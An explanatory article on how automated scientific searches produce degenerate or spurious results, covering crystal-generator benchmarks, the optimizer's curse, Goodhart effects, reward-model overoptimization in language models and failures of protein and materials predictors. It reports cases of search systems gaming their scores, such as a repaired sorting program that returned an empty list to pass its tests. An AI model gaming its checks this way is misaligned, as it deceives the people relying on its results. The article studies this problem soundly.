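# Degenerate solutions and spurious discoveries in automated scientific search

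## How can an automated search succeed by its own score and discover nothing?

Automated search uses computers to find things that people cannot easily design by hand, such as crystals, molecules, formulas, proofs and experiments. A program proposes candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to propose next. The scores can rise without the search getting any closer to what the researchers wanted. In a well-known early case from 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He selected them for speed over the ground, measured as average velocity during ten simulated seconds, and hoped they would develop legs or some way of slithering. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, recount that the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into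 speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting every creature settle before measuring its speed.

### The loop and its score

Sims's program worked correctly. The toppling creatures did move fast, and it measured their speed accurately. Looking at each part of the search shows why the program kept them.

One part of the search, the proposer, produces candidates. Sims's proposer copied, mutated and recombined the descriptions of earlier creatures. In other searches, a neural network generates crystal structures or a language model writes short programs. A second part, the evaluator, scores each candidate. The evaluator may be a formula, a simulation, a trained model, a checking program or a laboratory instrument. The search keeps the high-scoring candidates, and the proposer builds the next round from them. Sims typically used 300 creatures per round, kept the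 best fifth, and ran 50 to 100 rounds.

The evaluator passes only the score back to the proposer. If the score leaves out a property that the researchers care about, that property has no effect on which candidates survive. Sims wanted locomotion, but his program maximised average velocity, so a creature could score well by toppling over instead of walking. A proxy score is a number that a search maximises in place of what the researchers want. An exploit is a way of raising that number without coming closer to the aim. A guard, such as Sims's settling period, is a rule added to block a known exploit.

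Exploits matter more because, as Lehman and colleagues observe, the loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended solution. Sims's creatures show why. Walking requires joints, forces and timing that work together before they produce any speed, while a tower needs only height. Random changes to a body will probably produce a tower first, and from then on a half-formed walker has to compete with it for a place in the next round.

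### Crystals, energies and the hull

Sims could see the fault by watching the animation. Faults in a proposed material are harder to spot because the evidence is mostly computed energies. Materials science also has some of the most thoroughly counted cases of search going wrong, and explaining them requires a few technical terms.

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, and the unit cell is the box that repeats. A program specifies a crystal by giving the shape of the box, the elements inside it and their positions. A newly generated structure is seldom at an energy minimum, so the next step is usually relaxation, in which a program gradually shifts the atoms and reshapes the box until the energy stops falling.

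The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of a material. DFT is too slow for a search that scores many thousands of candidates, so most searches use a machine-learned potential, a model trained mostly on DFT results to predict the energies and forces of atoms. This is a type of surrogate model, a fast trained model that replaces a slow calculation or an experiment. Researchers then use DFT only to check a sample of the results.

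A low energy does not by itself make a crystal stable, since the same atoms might have a lower energy if they separated into other substances. *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, a documentation page from the Materials Project, a large public database of computed materials, explains how to make the comparison. One first subtracts the energies of the pure elements from the energy of each material and divides by the number of atoms. For barium titanate, BaTiO₃, this means subtracting the energies of one barium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms and dividing by five. One then plots these energies against composition for every known phase (a distinct substance made of those elements) and draws the lowest boundary that straight lines between the phases can form, called the convex hull. Each point on the hull gives the lowest energy that any mixture of known phases can reach at that composition.

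The energy above the hull is the gap between a candidate and that mixture:

energy above the hull = E(candidate) − min Σ wᵢ E(phase i)

All energies are per atom, wᵢ is the share of atoms in phase i, and the minimum is over all mixtures with the candidate's overall composition.

Suppose two elements, A and B, each have energy 0 and form one known compound, AB, at −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A search proposes a new crystal, A₃B, with a computed energy of −0.20 eV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B could instead separate into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB, with half the atoms in each phase. That mixture has an energy of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.50) = −0.25 eV per atom, so the candidate lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. It is lower in energy than the pure elements, but it could still release energy by separating into A and AB. If its energy were −0.30 eV per atom, it would lie below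 the existing hull and become a new corner of it.

Whether A₃B looks stable also depends on which phases are on the list. If nobody had recorded AB, the hull would be flat at zero, and A₃B would lie 0.20 eV per atom below it and look very stable. A sparse hull is one built from so few known phases that almost any candidate looks stable.

*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that generate crystals, uses the thresholds common in the field. A structure at or below the hull counts as stable, and one up to 0.1 eV per atom above it counts as metastable, meaning that it might persist even though a lower-energy arrangement exists, as diamond does. A₃B would pass by this rule. Betala and colleagues describe the range as a heuristic that does not guarantee metastability, because a small disturbance may be enough to move a structure inside it toward a lower-energy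 arrangement. According to the Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms*, hull energies normally refer to zero temperature, and errors in DFT can be significant for some groups of elements. The glossary also describes values above 0.2 eV per atom as very large, though the ceiling varies with the chemistry.

### What a crystal search maximises

The usual summary score for a crystal generator is mSUN, the share of its output that counts as metastable, unique and novel. A structure is unique if no other structure in the same batch matches it, and novel if no structure in a reference database matches it. LeMat-GenBench uses a reference database of about five million entries.

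Betala and colleagues tested 12 generators, using 2,500 structures from nearly every one, and measured the share of structures that were unique, novel and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. MatterGen scored highest, at 15.8%. Under a stricter standard, which required structures to be unique, novel and on or below the hull, no generator exceeded 1%. A baseline with no generative model scored 14.1% on the looser measure. It put random, charge-balanced sets of elements into known crystal patterns and kept those that a machine-learned potential placed within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. That filter selects for one of the three properties in the score, so the comparison is not quite even, but it does suggest how much filtering alone can raise a score of this type.

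Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a crystal generator with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In each round their program generated 64 crystals, relaxed them with a machine-learned potential, scored them for stability, novelty and variety, and used the scores to adjust the generator. After 750 rounds, mSUN had risen from 13.4% to 45.5%. The team then checked a sample of structures from across the project with DFT, which had played no part in the score. Where enough known phases were available for comparison, DFT agreed with the potential on 63 of 67 claims of metastability. This kind of search can therefore produce candidates that pass an outside check, at least a computational one.

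In a control experiment that had the opposite result, the team drew 47,795 crystals from the original generator, without training it further, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. This raised the metastable share of the valid structures from 27.2% to 65.6%, but the novel share fell from 82.1% to 11.5%, and mSUN dropped to 7.7%, well below the figure for unselected crystals. This is probably because the generator had learned from known materials, and the most stable arrangements of familiar elements are often already on record. Betala and colleagues also found that higher stability went with lower novelty, on average, across their 12 generators.

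mSUN corrects for this by counting novelty, and it is a better proxy than stability alone. It is still a long way from the aim, which is a compound that a chemist can make and that is useful for something. Low energy stands in for the possibility of making the compound, zero temperature for real conditions, DFT for nature, a machine-learned potential for DFT, and a database for everything that people already know. Each substitution is reasonable. Each also leaves room for candidates that score well for the wrong reason, and even plain magnesium in a different packing can count towards mSUN.

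### Five kinds of failure

A high-scoring candidate can be worthless in a fairly small number of ways, and each requires a different check to detect.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The candidate breaks a physical law that the evaluator does not enforce | A search for low-energy forms of carbon put all the atoms at the same point in space (Lehman and colleagues) |
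| Trivial | It meets the stated conditions without doing the task | A search meant to repair a sorting program made it always return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted (Lehman and colleagues) |
| Overfitted to the data | It fits an accident of the data or the set-up | Simulated foragers relied on the strict alternation of food and poison and ignored what the items were (Lehman and colleagues) |
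| Misidentified in the laboratory | The sample exists, but it is not what the report says it is | Critics raised this objection to materials reported by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley |
| Already known | The result is correct, and somebody had it before | Selecting crystals for stability alone returned mostly recorded structures (Prakash and colleagues) |

Impossible and trivial candidates are degenerate solutions, which satisfy the conditions as written but in a meaningless way. They usually do no harm beyond embarrassing the team that ran the search, since a specialist who looks at the output will often recognise them at once. The physicists who received the carbon result needed no further experiment to reject it. Overfitted, misidentified and already known results are harder to catch, because each one looks like what the researchers hoped to find. The foraging networks had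 excellent scores, and the researchers worked out what had happened only after they noticed that the networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. A result of any of these three kinds becomes a spurious discovery if someone reports it as a new finding.

The kinds overlap. A laboratory that misidentifies a sample may have made a known compound, so one error can put a result in two rows of the table. The word "artefact" covers any result that came from the search, the evaluator or the data rather than from the thing under study.

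A search can return degenerate solutions and still make real discoveries. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs that construct mathematical objects, returned vectors that were all the same, because these triggered an edge case in the score. It also found larger cap sets (sets of points in a grid with no three on a line) than anyone had before, which gave the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound on their size. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports both results and remarks that optimisation does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole.

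### How widespread such results are

*AI Finds A Way* is the second of two collections of cases that together form the broadest record of this behaviour. Lehman and colleagues compiled the first by writing to mailing lists for researchers who use digital evolution, meaning search by mutation and selection as in Sims's work. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes covering the work of more than 50 researchers. For the second, Dharna and colleagues collected cases from machine learning in general. Their 26 accounts cover the work of more than 100 researchers; 16 are new and 10 come from interviews, papers and other public sources. Only four of the 26 concern scientific research itself, and the others involve games, robots, language models and similar systems.

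The collections are good evidence that the problem is not limited to one algorithm or period. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning later produced body shapes very similar to Sims's falling towers, and that a simulated humanoid in another project moved forward on its hips with almost no foot contact. When different methods produce similar exploits decades apart, the cause is more likely to be the scores than any one program.

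The collections provide much less evidence about frequency. Lehman and colleagues judge that a mismatch between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises its users, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI. These are experienced researchers' opinions and may well be right, but neither collection can supply a rate, because nobody counted the searches that ran without incident. The 2026 call for contributions was specifically for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially with behaviour that could seem unsafe, so contributors had no reason to submit ordinary runs. The totals of 32 and 26 are not counts of failures either, because both collections include legitimate successes that surprised the people involved.

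There is also a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues note that papers normally present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones, and so leave out the exploits that a team fixed along the way. Researchers still share these stories as anecdotes and jokes. Sims's web page about his project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, points visitors to a video of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying practitioners as a next step.

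Calculating a failure rate requires counting every output of a search, good and bad, and crystal benchmarks do this for at least one kind of failure. In the LeMat-GenBench results, 95.1% of the structures from MatterGen were valid and unique and 70.5% were also novel, so about a quarter of its output repeated crystals already in the database. PLaID++, which was trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest metastable share of the 12 generators. Its corresponding figures were 77.8% and 24.2%, so more than half of its output was already known.

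## Why does searching harder make the best-looking result less trustworthy?

A search can go wrong even when its score contains no loophole. Every evaluator makes errors, and one that is right on average still rates some candidates too high and others too low. Because the search keeps the highest scores, it disproportionately selects overrated candidates. The typical error in the winning score grows with the number of candidates.

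### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that each candidate's score is the sum of two parts:

score = true value + error

Suppose also that both parts follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variance A for the true values and variance B for the errors, and that the error is independent of the true value. A researcher who sees a score s cannot tell how it divides between the two. But a true value of v requires an error of exactly s − v, so the probability of v is proportional to

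exp(−v²/2A) × exp(−(s − v)²/2B)

The first factor favours ordinary true values, and the second favours small errors. Their product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where v/A = (s − v)/B. Solving for v gives

expected true value = s × A/(A + B)

When true values and errors have equal variance, half of any score is error on average. With a million candidates and both variances equal to 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.86, so the top score averages about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. That candidate's expected true value is about 3.4, and the rest of its score is error.

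With only 100 candidates, the top score would be about 3.5 and its expected true value about 1.8. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the top score overstates that candidate's value by nearly twice as much. A noisier evaluator makes the overstatement much worse. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, the top score among a million is about 15 and the expected true value is about 1.5.

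Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it averages about 2.

The curse requires only that someone chooses the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value, and that the estimates for an option of any given true value average out to that value. It does not depend on normal distributions or independent errors. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That second estimate is correct on average, and the truly best option is worth at least as much as the winner. So the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high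 as the winner's true value, and it is higher if errors sometimes put the wrong option on top. An evaluator biased towards high scores would add to the disappointment.

The effect is smaller when the true values lie far apart, because errors then rarely change their order. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some of their original figures after finding a mistake in a simulation, but this pattern still held. Their Bayesian remedy shrinks every estimate towards the value expected before seeing it, as the factor A/(A + B) does above. The same inflation occurs when a team compares many models on one test set and reports the best result.

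### Rare targets and false alarms

Many searches end in a yes-or-no test instead of a ranking. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is real, and that a test passes 90% of the real candidates and 1% of the false ones. Among a million candidates, 100 are real and 999,900 are false. The test passes 90 of the real ones and 9,999 of the false ones, so fewer than 1% of the candidates that pass are real. This happens even though the test is quite accurate, because false candidates outnumber real ones by about 10,000 to 1.

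These rates are close to those of good crystal models. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, a benchmark of how well surrogate models identify stable crystals. Its test set contains about 215,000 structures, made by swapping elements in known crystals, and DFT places about 33,000 of them on or below the hull. According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, eSEN-30M-OAM, a strong model from 2025, passes 92.3% of the stable crystals and 1.3% of the unstable ones. Its precision, the share of passed crystals that are stable, is 92.8%.

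That precision depends heavily on 15% of the test set being stable. If the two pass rates stayed the same but only one crystal in 100 were stable, precision would drop to about 42%. At one in 10,000, it would be 0.7%. In practice the pass rates would change somewhat, since a pool of wildly unstable candidates would produce fewer false positives than a pool of borderline ones. Still, low base rates are realistic. In the five sets of 2,500 generated crystals that Prakash and colleagues compared, between 0.3% and 2.9% were unique, novel and on or below the hull.

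Bartel and colleagues (2020), in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*, had already raised this problem for models that predict stability from a chemical formula alone. They measured false positive rates of 25–38% and warned to expect a much higher rate in a search for new materials, which must cover a huge number of possible compounds.

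In the example above, a second test with the same pass rates would raise the real share from under 1% to about 45% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Surrogate models trained on similar data do not make fully independent errors. Riebesell and colleagues report that the machine-learned potentials they compared were all wrong together on about 4% of examples. They take this low figure as a sign that the models differ, but independent errors would produce a far lower one.

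### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a surrogate model by its mean absolute error, the average size of its mistakes. But a crystal search needs the model to place candidates on the correct side of a threshold at zero energy above the hull. Riebesell and colleagues found that many candidates lie close to that threshold, where a small error is enough to make an unstable crystal appear stable. They use the term "triangle of peril" for the range in which a model's average error exceeds the candidate's distance from the threshold.

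The imaginary crystal A₃B, 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, lies in that zone for some models. MACE-MP-0, a widely used potential from 2023, has a mean absolute error of 0.057 eV per atom. If its errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, it would place A₃B below the hull about one time in four. Across the whole benchmark, 42% of the crystals that MACE-MP-0 predicted to be stable were unstable.

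Reducing a model's average error can even make its decisions worse. Riebesell and colleagues compared a neural network called CGCNN with a variant, CGCNN+P, whose training data included slightly distorted crystals. The variant had a lower mean absolute error (0.113 eV per atom, down from 0.138) but also lower precision (39.2%, down from 43.6%). Its predictions clustered more tightly around zero, so smaller errors were enough to move a crystal across the threshold.

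Bartel and colleagues' work helps explain why stability is so much harder to predict than energy. As Riebesell and colleagues summarise it, models given only the chemical formula predicted formation energies (energies relative to the pure elements) with useful accuracy, but did much worse at predicting whether a compound would decompose. Stability depends on a small difference between the compound's energy and the energies of its competitors. DFT makes errors too, but they tend to be systematic and so partly cancel in the subtraction, whereas the trained models' errors were more random and did not cancel.

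Newer models have reduced the problem considerably. In late November 2026, the top model on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had a mean absolute error of 0.017 eV per atom and a precision of 93.1%. These figures measure agreement with DFT on a test set rich in stable crystals, so the base-rate calculation still applies.

### When a few errors are very large

The factor A/(A + B) comes from normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose true values and errors each have a variance of 1, and a candidate scores 10. A true value of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 70 billion times as probable as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. A very high score therefore still indicates a good candidate, because it is much more likely to come from a large true value and a large error together than from an extreme error alone.

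Heavy-tailed errors reverse this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the probability density of large errors falls as the fourth power of their size, for instance, an average candidate with an error of 10 is thousands of times more likely than an even split between quality and error. The highest scores then come mostly from average candidates that the evaluator greatly overrated.

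Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They studied how the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to the average for all candidates, so extreme selection does no better than choosing at random. If the tail of the errors instead falls faster than any exponential, as in a normal distribution, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

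Both results assume that error and true value are independent, and the heavy-tailed case also requires a regularity condition on the errors. Kwa and colleagues show why independence matters with a counterexample in which the evaluator makes no errors on very good or very bad candidates, but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet almost all candidates scoring above any sufficiently high threshold are mediocre, because errors can give them scores that even excellent candidates rarely attain. Something similar could easily happen with crystals if a model's predictions are most accurate for the familiar, stable ones.

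Whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues examined models that score the answers of language models and found distributions consistent with light tails. The error figures for models that evaluate crystals look less reassuring. For normally distributed errors, the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. On Matbench Discovery, the ratio is about 1.8 for MACE-MP-0 and 3.7 for the newer eSEN-30M-OAM. The newer model's mean absolute error is about two-thirds lower, but its root-mean-square error is only a third lower. It is much more accurate on typical crystals, but a small number of large errors seem to have persisted.

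These ratios suggest heavy tails but do not establish them. Some of the large disagreements may come from faulty DFT calculations in the test set, and only errors that make a crystal look too stable can mislead a search for stable crystals. Researchers already treat extreme scores as suspect. Prakash and colleagues gave the lowest basic reward to any structure that their potential placed more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, because they considered such a value a sign that the potential had failed, not a realistic discovery.

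### When true quality rises and then falls

When errors are normally distributed and independent, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, though the increase is smaller than it appears. In some searches, however, true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they treated the scores from one large scoring model as the true quality. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate the large model's choices between pairs of answers, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly.

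In one version of the experiment, they generated n answers to a question and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The true score followed the curve

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes the damage from searching further. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger scoring models had a smaller β, so search could go further before quality fell.

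The optimizer's curse cannot explain the downward part of this curve, at least under the normal model. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range on which the scoring model was trained. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the model may learn that length is good in general, and a search will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

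A search moves towards unfamiliar candidates, even if they are no better on average, because the evaluator makes larger errors on them. In the earlier example, there were a million candidates with a true-value variance of 1. If 99% of them resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 1% are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 3, nearly all of the 100 highest scores will come from the unfamiliar 1%. The expected true value of those unfamiliar candidates is only about 0.8, compared with about 2.8 for the 100 highest-scoring familiar candidates. Some search methods therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each candidate's score.

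In crystal searches, models may also tend to mistake unfamiliar structures for stable ones. Riebesell and colleagues found that models were more likely to call a crystal stable when it lay 0.2 eV per atom above the hull than to call it unstable when it lay 0.2 eV per atom below. They suspect that this comes from training data with an unusually high share of stable materials, which would teach a model to assign low energies even to high-energy arrangements. They also found that models that predicted energy directly, without first relaxing the structure, dropped to a precision of 60% or less within their first 5,000 picks. For many of these models, precision then recovered slightly somewhere between 5,000 and 30,000 picks, so their highest-ranked crystals were less reliable than some of those ranked lower.

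The problem can grow from round to round when the proposer learns from the scores. Picking the best of n answers only selects from what the original generator produces, and the KL divergence from that generator grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, each update started from the previously updated model, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A search that builds each generation from the previous winners can therefore move much further from the data its evaluator learned from.

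More training data allows more search, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation. The achievable gain then grows with the square root of the logarithm, so doubling it means raising the amount of relevant data to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand relevant comparisons to a trillion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, this growth pattern fitted the results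 better than the alternatives that Aouad and colleagues tried.

It is unclear how closely crystal searches follow these language-model curves, but Prakash and colleagues measured two points. They ran their reinforcement learning without the rule that penalises single-element structures, and mSUN rose from 13.4% to 37.6%. However, 53.5% of the structures counted in the higher figure were pure elements in new packings. Excluding those, the share rose only from about 13% to 17.5%, so compounds made up less than a fifth of the apparent gain. Unlike the true score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the yield of compounds did not fall, but it rose much more slowly than the proxy score.

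### Does more search still find more real hits?

One could object that a lower success rate does not matter if the total number of discoveries goes up. There is good evidence for this in drug discovery, where docking programs score how well a molecule fits into a protein. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a search of 99 million molecules with one of 1.7 billion. Both looked for inhibitors, molecules that block an enzyme, in this case β-lactamase, which bacteria use to break down antibiotics. In the larger search, the share of tested molecules that worked doubled, the molecules were more potent, and the researchers found fifty times as many inhibitors.

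Researchers also tested 1,521 molecules from the larger search in the laboratory, about 35 times as many as the 44 from the smaller one. The extra testing therefore probably accounts for most of the fifty-fold increase in inhibitors. But the doubled hit rate is evidence that a larger search can improve the top of the list, and it comes from laboratory tests, which do not share the docking score's errors.

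Models that predict crystal stability can also be more precise among their top-ranked candidates. EquiformerV2 + DeNS, one of the potentials that Riebesell and colleagues tested, had a precision of 77% over all the crystals it called stable, but about 97% among the 10,000 it ranked as most stable. With an evaluator this good, a high rank makes a candidate more likely to be stable, even if its predicted energy is too low.

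So the objection is correct as long as the ranking still helps separate real candidates from false ones among the scores the search selects, and someone has the capacity to check the results. In the earlier base-rate example, searching ten million candidates instead of one million would pass 900 real candidates instead of 90, along with about 100,000 false ones. A laboratory that could test only 100 of them, chosen at random, would expect to find about one real candidate in either case. Testing the 100 with the highest scores would do better if the errors were light-tailed and similar across candidates. If a few very large errors filled the top of the list, it could do worse than choosing at random.

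## How do searches arrive at physically impossible answers?

Evaluators make some of their largest errors on candidates that could not exist, such as crystals with overlapping atoms or bridges joined only at points of zero width. How to catch such an error depends on why the evaluator scored the candidate well.

### Holes in an energy surface

Atoms repel each other strongly at short distances. A machine-learned potential has to learn this from examples, but its training data contain few structures in which atoms nearly overlap, so it extrapolates their energies. These extrapolations can create a "hole", a region where the predicted energy is far too low. Relaxation, which moves atoms to lower the predicted energy, will carry a structure into the hole and leave it there.

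*Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) describes small holes in one potential. When the researchers relaxed structures from high-temperature simulations with this potential, many ended up with a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms (Å, tenths of a nanometre) apart, compared with about 3.5 Å between neighbouring atoms in solid lead. The simulations, which visit structures according to how probable they are, had never produced these arrangements, so the holes must be tiny. A different relaxation program also reached them less often. A hole that is harmless in a thermal simulation can therefore still spoil a search that always moves to lower energy.

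*How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) distinguishes false minima, which trap a simulation in a wrong structure, from false maxima, which keep it from reaching a real one. False maxima are harder to notice, because a false minimum at least produces a strange structure that someone may question.

The most thorough recent test is *Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization* (Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026). They used 12 potentials to search for the lowest-energy structures of 12 compounds from the chemical formula, in nearly every case without structural hints. Each search began with 100 random structures and ran for 100 generations of mutation and recombination, for a total of about 10,000 relaxations. They then recalculated the best candidates with DFT.

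All 12 potentials failed on one compound, silver perchlorate (AgClO₄), in which each chlorine atom sits at the centre of four oxygen atoms. They gave the lowest energy to structures in which some of the oxygen had paired up into O₂ molecules. For eleven of the potentials, this energy was between 0.157 and 0.221 eV per atom below that of the accepted structure, a gap wider than the 0.1 eV window for metastability. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the potentials wrongly placed molecular oxygen in such a solid because their training data contained too little of it.

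Part of that energy drop may be real chemistry. Silver perchlorate breaks down into silver chloride and oxygen when heated, and standard heats of formation place those products about 0.17 eV per atom below it. The potentials could therefore be roughly right that releasing oxygen lowers the energy, but wrong in predicting that the result is a crystal. Real chemistry cannot explain the result from the twelfth potential, MACE-MATPES, which placed its lowest-energy structure about 10 eV per atom below the accepted one. Separating tungsten, one of the most strongly bound solids, completely into atoms takes only about 9 eV per atom.

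For the other compounds, artefacts of this kind were rare in the newer models. M3GNet, a 2022 potential trained on about 200,000 structures, gave some other structure a lower energy than the DFT ground state in nine of the ten remaining compounds for which the team tabulated results. Several newer potentials were trained on more than 100 million structures, and most of them identified the DFT ground state nearly every time.

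This suggests that more data will close the holes, and Marcial and colleagues expect retraining on structures that contain O₂ to fix the silver perchlorate problem easily. But for single molecules, *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) found unphysical minima in all the machine-learned potentials it explored. These minima were structures with the wrong bonds or with hydrogen atoms bonded more than once. The same exploration with a fast approximate quantum method found none. The problem was worse in potentials trained specifically on data from these energy surfaces, which suggests that extra data can make a surface rougher. So the choice of structures in the new data probably matters a good deal.

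### Proteins that satisfy only the predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose sequence determines the shape it folds into. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program, predicts this shape and estimates how reliable each prediction is. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2 to search for new proteins in which several identical chains fit together symmetrically. Their program started from a random sequence, made random changes and favoured those that improved a score combining AlphaFold2's confidence with a measure of symmetry. Successful runs typically took a few hundred steps to reach a sequence that AlphaFold2 confidently predicted would form the desired assembly.

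The team chose 150 high-scoring designs and put the genes for them into bacteria. Almost none produced a significant amount of soluble protein. Of the few that dissolved slightly, none had both the intended number of chains and the expected folding pattern.

The fault lay in the sequences, not the shapes. Wicky and colleagues kept the predicted backbones (the path each chain takes through space) and replaced the sequences with new ones from ProteinMPNN, a neural network that proposes sequences for a given backbone. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 dissolved well, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture. At least 21 had the right number of chains by the strictest measurement. Crystal structures of seven designs matched the predictions with a median deviation of 0.6 Å, less than half the length of a typical carbon-carbon bond.

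AlphaFold2 learned from natural proteins, and evolution had already removed most sequences that clump or fail to fold, so it had little opportunity to learn what a bad sequence looks like. Wicky and colleagues suspect that their search overfitted, producing bad sequences that AlphaFold2 wrongly scored highly. When they redesigned the proteins, they generated the sequences with a separate program that had no access to AlphaFold2's score. They still used AlphaFold2 to check the results, but evaluated only dozens of sequences per backbone instead of hundreds in a row. Both changes make it less likely that a sequence is selected because AlphaFold2 scored it wrongly, but the experiment does not show which change mattered more.

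Later design methods have largely kept this division of labour. *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* describes the same rescue attempt on failed designs from Rosetta, an older program based on energy calculations. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, researchers designing proteins to bind a chosen target raised their success rate eightfold to thirtyfold by discarding designs in which AlphaFold had low confidence. AlphaFold was a useful filter for designs made by other means, but it had been a poor target for direct optimisation.

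### Molecules without charge or hydrogen

A model can also fit its data well but fail to account for a physical property, because neither the data nor the inputs represent it. Drug researchers increasingly use co-folding programs, which predict the shape of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it. Most of the experimental structures used to train these programs come from X-ray crystallography, which seldom shows hydrogen atoms. But a molecule's charge often depends on whether it has gained or lost a hydrogen ion. In water, methylamine (CH₃NH₂) gains one and becomes positive, while acetic acid (CH₃COOH) loses one and becomes negative. At the acidity of blood, more than 99% of each is in its charged form. Charge strongly affects where a molecule binds, since opposite charges attract and like charges repel.

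In a 2026 preprint, researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology tested four co-folding programs (AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix-v1) on these two molecules. According to Rambler's *Не понимают элементарную химию*, a Russian news report, the programs gave inconsistent answers even though the molecules are simple and well studied, and none stood out as better than the rest. Ivan Gushchin, who heads the laboratory, said that the programs do not take charge into account. He wants them to give the same answer whatever the molecule's input format, and wants their training to reflect that molecules can change charge.

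The bonds were also systematically too short. In the most extreme case, one program placed two bonded atoms 0.0075 nanometres apart. The carbon–nitrogen bond in methylamine is about 0.147 nanometres long, roughly 20 times that distance. Two carbon nuclei 0.0075 nanometres apart would repel each other with an energy of thousands of electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts for a chemical bond. Almost any energy calculation would rule out such a structure, but these programs learn where atoms usually lie and don't have to calculate energy. Neither Rambler nor Vesti.ru's *Нейросети уличили в незнании химии при создании лекарств* gives the number of predictions or the share with extreme bonds, so it is unclear from these reports how often such failures occur.

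A test with published counts suggests that chemical errors are common. Goddard and Croll (2026) used several programs to predict how 52 antiviral drugs would bind to HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs. They inferred the hydrogen atoms from each predicted shape, compared them with those in the real molecule, and checked chirality, the handedness that distinguishes some molecules from their mirror images.

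| Program | Molecules analysed | Wrong hydrogens | Wrong handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 52 | 22 | 27 |
| OpenFold 3, preview 1 | 52 | 27 | 25 |
| OpenFold 3, preview 2 | 51 | 22 | 16 |
| Boltz-2 | 52 | 16 | 27 |
| Boltz-2 with steering | 50 | 9 | 3 |

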